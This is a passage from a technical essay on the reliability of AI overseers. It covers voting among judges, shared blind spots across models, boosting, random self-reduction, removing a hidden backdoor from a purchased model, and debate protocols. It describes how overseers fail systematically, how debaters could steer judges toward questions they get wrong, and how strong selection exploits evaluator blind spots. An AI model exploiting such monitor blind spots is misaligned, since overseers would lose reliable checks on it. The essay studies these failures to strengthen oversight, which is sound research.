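Repetition helps some judges. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority vote of three runs agreed with human judgements more often than a single run did on average. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, the majority vote was more accurate than even the best of the three runs. Turning off random sampling, so that the model always gave the same output, lowered accuracy. A judge can therefore become perfectly consistent without becoming more accurate, because it also repeats its errors.

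Peng and colleagues tested voting on a fifth of their cases, using six judges with up to nine votes each. Most of the gain came within three to five votes. On research reports, the largest gain for any judge was 1.2 points, while on coding agents' work, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 4.5 points with seven votes. The coding cases averaged about 49,000 tokens, compared with 7,000 for the reports, so a judge may have been more likely to miss something on one run and find it on the next.

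One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, got worse on the coding cases when more votes were added. It gained 0.6 points with three votes, but lost 0.1 with five, 1.3 with seven and 3.6 with nine. To explain this, the researchers divided the requirements by how often the judge was right about each one over the nine runs. It was right more than half the time on 80.2% of them and less than half the time on 19.8%. Its accuracy on this second group fell as votes were added.

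| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on requirements it usually got wrong | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

The final 0% is true by definition, because the researchers put a requirement in this group if most of the same nine verdicts were wrong. The 10.5% accuracy of single verdicts is more informative, because it would have been nearly 50% if these errors had been close to coin tosses. The judge was wrong about nine times in ten, so most of its errors on this group were repeatable. The 3.6-point loss is less certain, because the test used only about 170 coding requirements and the score gives equal weight to four categories. The smallest category has about 18 requirements, so one changed verdict there could move the total by about a point.

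In two other studies, voting made almost no difference. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) collected twelve responses from each of four models to each of 30 questions about legal documents. Three-call votes changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points, at three times the cost. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times on every question, so voting could not change its decisions. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), a judge compared the meaning of speech transcripts. Three votes raised its correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, but five votes gave a lower correlation than three.

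Another way to measure repetition is by how many votes a judge needs before its majority verdict settles. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) took the majority of 50 trials as the reference and found that a single trial matched it 86.6% of the time. On the 15 questions where the verdict changed most often, 15 trials were needed to match it 90% of the time, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. Such numbers are expected when a judge is almost equally likely to give either verdict. A judge who gives one of two verdicts 55% of the time needs about 270 votes for a 95% chance that the majority matches its more frequent verdict.

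The paper recommends at least 10 to 20 trials when a decision needs high confidence. That is reasonable advice for getting a stable verdict, but the trials are compared with the judge's own majority verdict, not with the truth. The fixed overseer would always match its majority verdict on the first trial, including in all the cases it gets wrong.

### A possible instance in judging safety research

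*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The benchmark has 92 pairs, each chosen because one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the 19 models tested were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

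Newer models have not clearly done better. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, while Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, all released in July 2026, scored 51% and 48% respectively. A judgement on which successive models stay near chance is at least a candidate for a region where a whole class of overseers fails.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 generate proposals, each in answer to a research question, then paired some that answered the same question and others that answered different ones. With the questions visible, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions but on only 31% of the 18 pairs that shared one. Sixteen of the 19 models scored below 50% on those 18 pairs. The models' written explanations suggest a common cause, since the models often favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were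 instructed not to focus on this. Such a bias would push q below 1/2 on the same pairs in every run, so more votes would make the wrong preference more certain.

Nobody has shown that this happens, because Baig and colleagues did not test repeated votes. They did combine four queries for each pair, showing the proposals in both orders and with the question visible or hidden, but those queries differ, so combining them is not repetition. When they repeated identical queries to measure consistency, the newer Claude models' probabilities moved by only a few percentage points on average, while those of several other models moved by more than ten. For those Claude models at least, repeated votes would probably return the same preference on most pairs.

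More thinking on a single judgement raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. Fable 5 also improved with more thinking when it scored proposals one at a time, and no other model improved in both formats. A model that thinks longer can find considerations that may never come up in a vote among short judgements. But with only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so Fable 5's gain could be partly luck.

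The labels record one researcher's preference, and other researchers disagreed with about a quarter of them, so a model may score near chance because its taste differs from the researchers' rather than because it can't recognise good research. The pairs were also selected for clear-cut preferences, so their difficulty can't be used to estimate how large a blind spot would be among the proposals an overseer normally judges.

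## What a vote among different overseers can add

Asking the same judge again can't supply information it never had, but a different judge may have that information. The hard-core lemma gives a condition under which a vote among enough different judges is right on most cases. Suppose that on every region of density 2δ, including weighted regions, at least one judge in the class has an edge greater than γ. Then no hard-core measure of that density exists, and by the version of the lemma in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, a vote among about log(1/δ)/γ² judges is right on at least 1 − δ of all cases. For δ = 1% and γ = 0.1, that is about 460 judges, before constant factors.

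Every region of that density needs a judge with an edge, but it can be a different judge for each region, and being right 60% of the time there is enough. Nobody can check all these regions. Boosting gets around this by testing only the ones where the current vote does badly.

### Building the vote

Boosting works as follows:

1. Start with any judge and compare its verdicts with the correct answers on a set of labelled cases.
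2. Give extra weight to the cases that the present vote gets wrong, until the vote is right on only half of the total weight.
3. Choose or train a judge that is right on more than half of that weight.
4. Add this judge to the vote and go back to step 2. Stop when the vote errs on less than δ of cases, or when no judge in the class passes step 3.

Suppose cases come in three equally common kinds, and each of three judges is always wrong on a different kind and right on the other two. Each judge is right two thirds of the time, and asking the same judge again doesn't improve on that. Boosting starts with the first judge, who is wrong on the first kind, so it puts half the weight on that kind and a quarter on each of the others. It then adds the second judge, who is right on three quarters of this weight. These two judges are both right on the third kind and split on the first two. The third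 judge is right on the first two, so a majority of all three is right on every case.

Step 2 also has to limit the weight of any single case, as the known proofs of the lemma do. For δ = 1%, the limit is 50 times the ordinary weight. Blanc and colleagues call methods with such a limit smooth boosting. They note that researchers blame the lack of a limit for the poor performance on noisy data of AdaBoost, a popular boosting method. Feldman also tests whether the *opposite* of the current vote does well on the weighted cases. If it does, the errors have too much weight, and the procedure shifts the vote slightly towards its opposite before looking for a new judge. Without this test, Feldman's method guarantees only an error of about twice the lowest achievable.

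### The need for trusted labels

Boosting needs the correct answers in every round, including for cases in the region where the judges fail. If the vote errs on 1% of cases, collecting 1,000 of its errors takes about 100,000 labelled cases drawn at random. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers from one judge needs no labels, though a developer needs some to find out whether the vote helped.

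A few wrong labels can also misdirect the procedure. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong and the vote is right on every case. The vote and the labels then disagree only on the mislabelled cases, so half of the weight goes to those cases. Any judge that passes step 3 must reproduce some of the labellers' mistakes.

This is a serious problem when the overseer judges a system more capable than itself. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that human approval does not indicate correctness on research tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If people label the cases by what they would approve, boosting will produce a vote that predicts human approval, including its blind spots. For experiments, Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can check and non-experts can't, or research problems whose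 answers appeared after the model's training cutoff. Both provide trusted labels, but a judge that learns from them might still fail on tasks that no expert can check.

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could show that at least 11% were. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those verdicts are consistent, so finding such a blind spot still requires labels.

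### Two reviewers who read different components

Suppose two reviewers check the interaction changes, which make up 2% of all changes in the code-review example. One reads A and the other reads B. Each approves if the format they see is unchanged, and a change passes only if both approve.

| A changed format | B changed format | The change is | Reader of A | Reader of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
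| no | no | safe | approves | approves | passes, correctly |
| no | yes | unsafe | approves | rejects | blocked, correctly |
| yes | no | unsafe | rejects | approves | blocked, correctly |
| yes | yes | safe | rejects | rejects | blocked, wrongly |

Each reviewer alone is right on half of these changes, but together they are right on three quarters. Since both are always right on ordinary changes, the total error falls from 1% to 0.02 × ¼ = 0.5%. The remaining errors are all false rejections. A policy that needs approval from both reviewers must leave both formats unchanged, so everything that passes is safe.

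The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the second reviewer. If a change passes when *either* reviewer approves, the combined verdict is correct only in the first row of the table. Accuracy on interaction changes falls to 25%, and the total error rises to 1.5%. Someone has to know enough about the changes, or have enough labelled examples, to choose the right rule.

The lemma doesn't guarantee this gain. No reviewer does better than chance on the interaction changes, so boosting would have no reviewer to add. A vote can still beat chance on those changes, because the lemma limits individual judges in the class, not combinations of them.

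No vote among reviewers who each read one component can beat 75%, however many reviewers it includes and however it weights them. Such a vote adds a score that depends on A to a score that depends on B, and approves if the total passes a threshold. To be right on every row, the totals for the two safe rows would have to pass and the totals for the two unsafe rows would have to fall short. This is impossible because both pairs of rows contain the same four scores, so their combined totals are equal. A coordinator who hears what each reviewer *found* can do better by approving whenever the two findings match, because the coordinator has information about both components.

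### When more components interact

Now suppose that data passes through k components, and that each format change reverses the order of the bytes. Two reversals cancel, so a change is safe if an even number of components change format. With k = 2, this is the example above. With more components, a reviewer who reads one is still at chance, and the best possible vote among such reviewers has an accuracy of

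1/2 + C(k − 1, m)/2ᵏ,

where m is (k − 1)/2 rounded down and C(k − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from k − 1.

| Components (k) | Passes only if all approve | Best vote | One judge who reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 63% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 53% | 69% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.1% | 62% | 100% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 56% | 100% |

For changes with ten components, the best vote approves if at most four reviewers report a change. If such changes make up 2% of the total, this vote lowers the overall error from 1% to about 0.75%, though about a third of those it approves are unsafe. Requiring all ten reviewers to approve would prevent every false approval, but it would also block 511 of every 512 safe changes.

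More ability doesn't always help either, because a judge who reads nine of the ten components is still exactly at chance. In principle, the majority vote of 1,023 well-chosen judges of this kind can be right on all but one of the 1,024 possible patterns of format changes. However, the majority wins by a single vote each time it is right. If each judge slipped at random 1% of the time, the vote would be right only about 56% of the time, while one judge who read all ten components and slipped just as often would be right 99% of the time. In this example, variety helps somewhat, and ability helps much more once it is enough to cover the whole problem.

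### How often different models make the same mistake

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that separates the effect of ability from the effect of variety. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two judges accept false claims, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the two judges each accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36. They then both accept the same 9.8% of false claims, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Replacing one judge with one less similar to the other, so that ρ falls to 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but improving both judges, so that each accepts 15% of false claims, reduces it to 6.8%.

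The measurements give even less support for mixing model families. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets, using probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by measuring the pair than by checking who made the models.

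*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. These figures don't apply directly to yes-or-no verdicts, since two judges who are wrong on the same case always give the same verdict. They matter when a judge checks an answer by solving the problem itself, because it will then accept any wrong answer that matches its own.

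Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by having nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, without seeing reference answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's answers.

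Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes become more alike as capability rises. Replacing weak judges with strong ones therefore reduces errors but may increase the share that the judges have in common. The finding also suggests that an overseer built from the same base model as the policy is a poor choice, though the study shows only a correlation.

### How much panels gain

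Kohli converts correlation into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. For k judges with an average error correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families. On a task with three possible answers, the correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the panel more accurate.

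*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a similar result. In this 2026 benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Besides correlation, panels can disappoint because weak members outvote a strong one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, formed every possible group of three from 15 models. On average, a group's majority vote scored 10 percentage points below its best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points below on an easier one. But among models of similar accuracy, combining three different models beat combining three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on the hard benchmark and 2.0 points on a mathematics benchmark, though the mathematics result could have been due to chance. So a developer with several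 equally good judges has some reason to mix them, but adding a worse judge for the sake of variety is likely to make the vote less accurate.

### Correlated errors and a common region at chance

It is tempting to take these correlations as evidence of a hard-core set, but correlations between pairs of judges can't settle whether one exists or whether a vote would help there. Take three judges who are each right half the time in some region, and suppose that the errors of any two are uncorrelated. The judges could still behave in any of these ways:

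| Number of judges who err on a case | All three err | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| varies independently | 12.5% | 50% |
| always one or three | 25% | 75% |
| always none or two | 0% | 25% |

The code reviewers illustrate both unusual patterns. Requiring both to approve is the same as taking a majority vote among the reader of A, the reader of B and a judge who rejects everything, and it produces the second row. If the third judge instead approves everything, one reader's approval is enough, which produces the last row.

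Chen proves that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine the rate β at which all of them fail together. A method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing which model to trust, can have an accuracy of at most 1 − β. For 67 models on mathematics problems, β was 5.2%, more than twice what a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. For 18 models on programming problems it was 7.9%, though this rests on only five problems.

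A high β shows that there is a region where the whole panel fails. In Kohli's data, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items and all nine were right on 290. The 51 shared errors and any 51 of the shared successes form a region where every judge, and every majority vote among them, is right exactly half the time. But this is the trivial construction from earlier applied to a panel, so a tenth judge might do well there.

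A low β doesn't rule out a hard-core set either. Two reviewers who read A and apply opposite rules never fail together on an interaction change, yet each performs at chance. If a question has four options, 15 models guessing independently would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time. So the Colombian law benchmark, where at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, doesn't show that the models make up for one another's errors. Chen found that the multiple-choice format alone can hide shared failures. On graduate-level science questions in that format, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers to 79 of the questions, they all failed on the same ten.

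These studies are good evidence that today's models share many errors and that combining them in a panel helps little. But testing a few existing judges can't establish that a whole class of judges is at chance on the same cases.

### Judges who influence one another

Even judges with different knowledge can make the same errors if one defers to the other. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who judged an AI system's answers knowing that it was usually but not always right. In their main experiment, people did online research to check the answers, and some also got research guidance from the system. Both groups became more confident in the system's answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong.

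A second experiment, which the preprint *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes in more detail, had 192 participants and used a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had outperformed both the people and the model alone. They suggest that participants had largely answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Someone who does this catches errors only where they already know the answer, so they add little once the model can answer more than they can. People's errors might stay more independent if they recorded a verdict before seeing the model's answer, but these experiments did not test that.

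Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, examined criticism among AI agents. In one task, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions required the program to catch nearly all cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both. When the agents ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. Having agents review each other's work until the reviewer approved it did not reliably close the gap, even when the instructions required reviewers to check the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models but not others.

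Much of the gap arose because agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice harm and try to fix it. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The safety lead resembles the code reviewer who reads every component, since both are responsible for how the components interact. The comparison is loose, because the safety score measured how teams traded safety against cost, not how accurately they judged each other's work. Every agent in a team also ran the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether reviewers with different blind spots would have done better.

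## Spreading errors out, tolerating them and detecting them

Voting fails when a judge, or a whole panel, makes the same mistake every time it sees a case. For some functions, the developer can get around this by asking about random other cases instead, which the judge usually gets right, and working out the answer from those.

### Asking about random cases instead

Take the earlier example in which data passes through k components and a change is safe if an even number of them change format. Describe each change by a string x of k bits, with a 1 for every component whose format changes. Let f(x) be 1 if the number of 1s is odd (unsafe) and 0 if it is even (safe). Add strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. Then f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any two strings, which makes f a linear function, and adding f(r) to both sides gives

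f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r).

For instance, if x = 1011 and r = 0110, then x + r = 1101. The string 1101 has three 1s and 0110 has two, so the right-hand side is 1 + 0 = 1, which is correct for 1011.

Now suppose a judge is right on 99% of all strings and always wrong on the other 1%. To get a verdict on a string x, we choose r at random, ask the judge about r and x + r, and add the two verdicts. The string r is equally likely to be any string, and so is x + r, because each string equals x + r for exactly one r. The judge therefore has a 1% chance of being wrong on each question, and the chance that it is wrong on at least one is at most 2%, even though the two questions depend on each other. So the sum is right at least 98% of the time for every x, including those the judge always gets wrong when asked directly.

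In *Randomness and Computation*, Rubinfeld and Chronis (2006) prove this bound and then take the majority over many choices of r. Three choices reduce the chance of error on any x to about 0.12%, and eleven reduce it to below one in ten million. Complexity theorists call the method random self-reduction. It makes repetition work against a concentrated error by spreading the error evenly over all cases, so that each has only a small chance of failure.

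The judge has to be right on most *random strings*, though, and our code reviewer isn't. With two components, the reviewer who reads only A gives the first bit of x as the verdict. The correct verdict is the sum of both bits, so the reviewer is right on half of all strings. Rewriting the question doesn't help, because the reviewer's verdicts on x + r and r add up to the first bit of x again. The reviewer's 99% accuracy came from the ordinary changes, which the rewriting never produces.

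A consistency check would not expose the problem either. A developer without correct answers could test whether a judge's verdicts on x and y add up to its verdict on x + y. Rubinfeld and Chronis state that verdicts which break this rule rarely enough must be close to some linear function. The reviewer of A never breaks it, because "the first bit of x" is a linear function, though the wrong one.

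### Why such a function was never hard

For any fixed r, the procedure "judge x + r, then add the verdict on r" is itself a judge, which flips certain bits of the input and perhaps reverses the verdict. Suppose the class of overseers includes all such judges. On every case, a random r gives the right verdict at least 98% of the time. The same is then true on average over any region of cases, however small, so at least one fixed r gives a judge that is right on at least 98% of that region.

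So there is no hard-core set of any density. A single judge with a 1% error rate is enough to rule one out. This is the easy case of the lemma, because a vote among three of these judges with well-chosen values of r is wrong on at most about 0.12% of all cases.

Functions that allow random self-reduction can still be hard, but only on a large share of inputs. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) cites Richard Lipton's result that polynomials over a large enough finite field allow such a reduction. A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 random questions instead of two, so if a judge errs on a share ε of inputs, the answer computed from its replies is wrong with probability at most (d + 1)ε on any input. For degree nine, this is below one half whenever ε is below 5%, so voting over repeated attempts works. If voting can't solve such a function on every input,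 then every judge who could take part must err on at least 5% of inputs, which rules out errors that persist on only 1%.

### Why most questions have no such rewriting

For about forty years, experts had to find these rewritings by hand. Erata and colleagues built a system that searches for them automatically. It found one for 64 of 80 functions, including the first known for the sigmoid, a curve common in neural networks. But all 80 are mathematical functions with known formulas. Nobody knows how to combine a program change under review with a random one so that the verdicts on two unrelated changes determine whether the original change is safe.

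Theoretical evidence also suggests that when no rewriting is known, the reason isn't always a lack of ingenuity. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* that these problems have no random self-reduction that fixes all its questions in advance, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists don't expect. In *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005) reached the same conclusion for a broader kind of self-correction, in which the random questions need not match the distribution exactly. Neither result covers the questions that developers put to overseers, but judging whether a plan or a proof is sound seems closer to these problems than to adding bits.

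*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to machine learning. In its example, a tax authority buys a fraud detector that is 90% accurate, but the seller has hidden a backdoor that clears chosen people. Such a backdoor can be impossible to detect, but the buyer may still be able to remove it. If the correct answer is close to a linear function of real-valued inputs, the buyer picks two random points on a line through the case in question, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random case. The buyer then uses the model's answers at those two points to extrapolate linearly to the case. Repeating this and taking the median gives an answer that the seller can shift only slightly.

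The method needs no labelled data and assumes nothing about the model beyond its average accuracy, which the buyer can check on a random sample. Beyond that, it depends entirely on the assumption about the truth. Even when that assumption holds, small errors in the model's answers grow by a factor of about 20n. For polynomials of degree d, the factor is on the order of (nd²)^d, which is 729,000 for ten inputs and degree three, ignoring constants.

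Goldwasser and colleagues also explain why a more familiar defence, randomised smoothing, doesn't give the same protection. Smoothing combines the answers for inputs *near* the case, so it fails if the attacker has corrupted the whole neighbourhood. Most practical ways of varying a question for an AI judge look more like smoothing. Renaming variables or rewording a task description changes the text the judge sees, but not whether the case is an interaction change.

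### Splitting a case so that no judge sees all of it

Christiano proposed meta-execution as a method for security amplification. It is an informal attempt to achieve a similar effect on questions without algebraic structure. The method turns the case into a tree of short messages that can contain pointers to other messages. Each copy of the agent sees only a few messages at a time, and it can follow a pointer, ask a fresh copy a question, or reply to whoever asked it.

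In the code-review example, one copy would check whether A's format changed, another whether B's did, and a third would compare their replies, like the coordinator in the previous section.

Christiano was more interested in attacks such as the magic phrase. If each copy handles one word, or a description of a few words, no copy needs to read the whole phrase. Copies can also vary their wording at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to get one copy to write the phrase to another.

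In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano tries to say when splitting should help. He defines the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a benign random process would produce Q. Half the time, this process picks a random question and then one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it. A sub-question is simpler than its parent if many parents could have led to it. For example, "When did this happen?" might come up in asking whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each parent leads to 16 sub-questions, a sub-question must leave out about five bits of information about its parent to count as simpler. Christiano hoped that every attack would be more complex than the pieces that reach any single copy. He doubted this was the right definition of complexity and expected a better one.

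In random self-reduction, each question on its own is independent of x, so whoever chose x has no influence over where that question lands. Meta-execution lacks this protection because its sub-questions still depend on the case. An author who knows how the copies split cases could look for a case whose pieces fall in a blind spot.

Splitting also destroys some abilities. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on Christiano's proposals, gave the example of translation. People who have learned French by exposure can translate a sentence but can't break the skill into steps, so a group in which nobody sees the whole sentence would translate badly and might resort to a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss, as long as the remaining abilities were enough to build up intelligent behaviour. The loss could be serious for an overseer, because splitting an output enlarges the blind spot if recognising a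 bad output requires seeing all of it. Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it had become clear meta-execution could not work on its own.

### Arguments that survive a bad region

A protocol can tolerate the errors instead of trying to remove them, by accepting only conclusions that don't depend on them. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute proposed this for AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges. Theoretical versions of debate are based on a long computation that consults the human at many points and would give a safe answer if someone ran it in full. Debate is a shortcut that examines only the disputed steps. But if the human is systematically wrong on some questions, even the full computation may go wrong.

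In Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the assumption is that the human is wrong on at most a share ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues against her. Bob gets an extra power:

1. He chooses a rule R that marks certain questions.
2. The rule may mark at most a share ε of questions under μ.
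3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob may replace the answer with anything he likes.

If the human's real errors make up at most an ε share of the answers, Bob could have marked exactly those errors as R. An argument that holds for every choice of R therefore also holds when R is the set of real errors. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that still holds whichever ε share of the answers is lost.

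Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's case depends on every answer in a chain of five, Bob wins by overwriting one. If it rests on a majority of 21 answers that all favour her, he can overturn ten and she still wins by one. With a million questions, he can overwrite 10,000 answers, and a simple majority would need more than 20,000 to withstand that.

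Random self-reduction gives Alice a robust argument that needs far fewer questions. If the dispute is over the value of a linear function at x, the protocol can draw a random r after Bob has fixed his rule, then ask about x + r and r. For any x, Bob's rule selects at least one of these two questions with probability at most 2ε, so a few dozen questions settle the dispute even if Bob had a million to choose from.

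The hard-core lemma affects the choice of ε. Each reviewer in our example errs on 1% of changes, but different reviewers err on different parts of the same 2%. Setting ε to 1% covers one reviewer's mistakes. ε has to be 2% to cover any reviewer in the class who might take over during the debate.

#### Which distribution the errors come from

Irving warns that the protocol is misleading until someone specifies μ. It could be the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the human, which may be very different. Debaters could learn to steer towards strange questions that the human nearly always gets wrong, even if the human is wrong on only 1% of natural questions. If debate makes no question more than C times as likely as it naturally is, the human's error rate can rise to at most Cε. With C = 50 and ε = 1%,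 that limit is 50%.

Developers can determine the second distribution from the debaters' behaviour, but they may not know the first. Under either distribution, the claim that the human's error rate is at most ε is still an assumption.

Irving also describes how Bob could state his rule without writing it down, since it would be far too long. The protocol takes a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the disputed question. One can then ask Cliff whether the rule marks some other question, and reset him afterward so that he can't adapt. Sampling questions from μ shows whether he marks too many. Irving says the weakness is that Cliff must have worked out his whole strategy in advance. If the debaters have limited ability, the protocol also protects only against bad regions that they can describe efficiently, so it may not protect against a hard-core set, which need not have a short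 description.

#### The exchange with Wei Dai

Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions we would ask the human have no known correct answers. Irving suggested two ways. Sometimes a larger team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, which provides some evidence about ε if we also know μ. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then reduce it a little, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

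The first suggestion measures only the errors that the better-resourced team can see, so if the team also errs in some region, the estimate of ε would be too small. The second sets ε to the error rate the system can tolerate, which might be higher or lower than the human's real error rate.

Dai's other objection concerns questions that depend on a few answers. In Dai's example, an oracle that knows whether any program eventually halts replaces the human, and the debate is about one program, T. Unless Alice can prove the answer herself, she needs the oracle's answers about T and closely related programs. These are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can mark all of them and stay well within ε. Alice then loses even though the oracle never makes a mistake. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply addressed only the choice of ε.

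The objection seems right for questions whose evidence is specific and rare. Whether a particular change is safe may depend on a handful of facts about two components, and Bob can overwrite them all. The protocol's failure is then a cautious one, since Alice can't establish a true statement but nobody accepts a false one. Still, an overseer that can't approve good work on specific questions isn't much use, which would push developers towards a smaller ε.

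#### Later protocols

Later work has made the conditions more precise. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol for "sufficiently stable" problems, roughly those whose answers don't change when the underlying judgements shift slightly. The protocol covers exactly the same problems as the earlier prover-estimator debate, with a stronger guarantee and simpler rules. The paper also proves that no protocol can improve on it without further assumptions about the structure of human judgements. This suggests that a cleverer debate format alone won't resolve Dai's difficulty, and that progress on fragile questions will have to come from knowing more about how people err.

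*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) addresses steering. A person questions a language model and accepts a claim only on the basis of checks it has passed, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. Because the model's answers influence the next question, the paper requires this limit to hold after every possible history of the dialogue. If each check passes a false claim at most half the time, whatever came before, a false claim passes all ten of ten checks less than 0.1% of the time. But if the limit holds only on average, the model may be able to steer all ten checks to questions that the person gets wrong.

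Such a limit is hard to establish in a blind spot, yet most debate protocols still rely on human judgement there. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a model of debate in which one system makes a series of claims and the other can stop at any one of them. The verifier then settles the disputed claim with the help of an oracle that stands in for human judgement. This reduces a huge computation to a single small question, but if that question lies in the blind spot, the debate is effectively decided by chance.

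Experimental results are consistent with this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites scaling laws from 2025 for four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Limiting how hard selection can push

A developer who can't remove the blind spot can limit how strongly the system selects for approval. In best-of-N, the number of samples also sets the strength of selection. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call inference-time pessimism. It gives each output y the weight

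max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where r̂(y) is the evaluator's score and β sets the degree of caution. The method chooses λ so that the weights average 1 over the original policy's outputs, then returns an output with probability proportional to its weight. The weights don't depend on N, so once N is large enough to estimate λ, more samples change almost nothing.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, pessimism can make an output at most 1 + 1/β times as likely as it was under the original policy, which is 11 times for β = 0.1. In the earlier example, the policy wrote bad outputs 1% of the time, the evaluator scored them highest, and best-of-500 returned one of them 99% of the time. Pessimism with β = 0.1 would return one at most 11% of the time.

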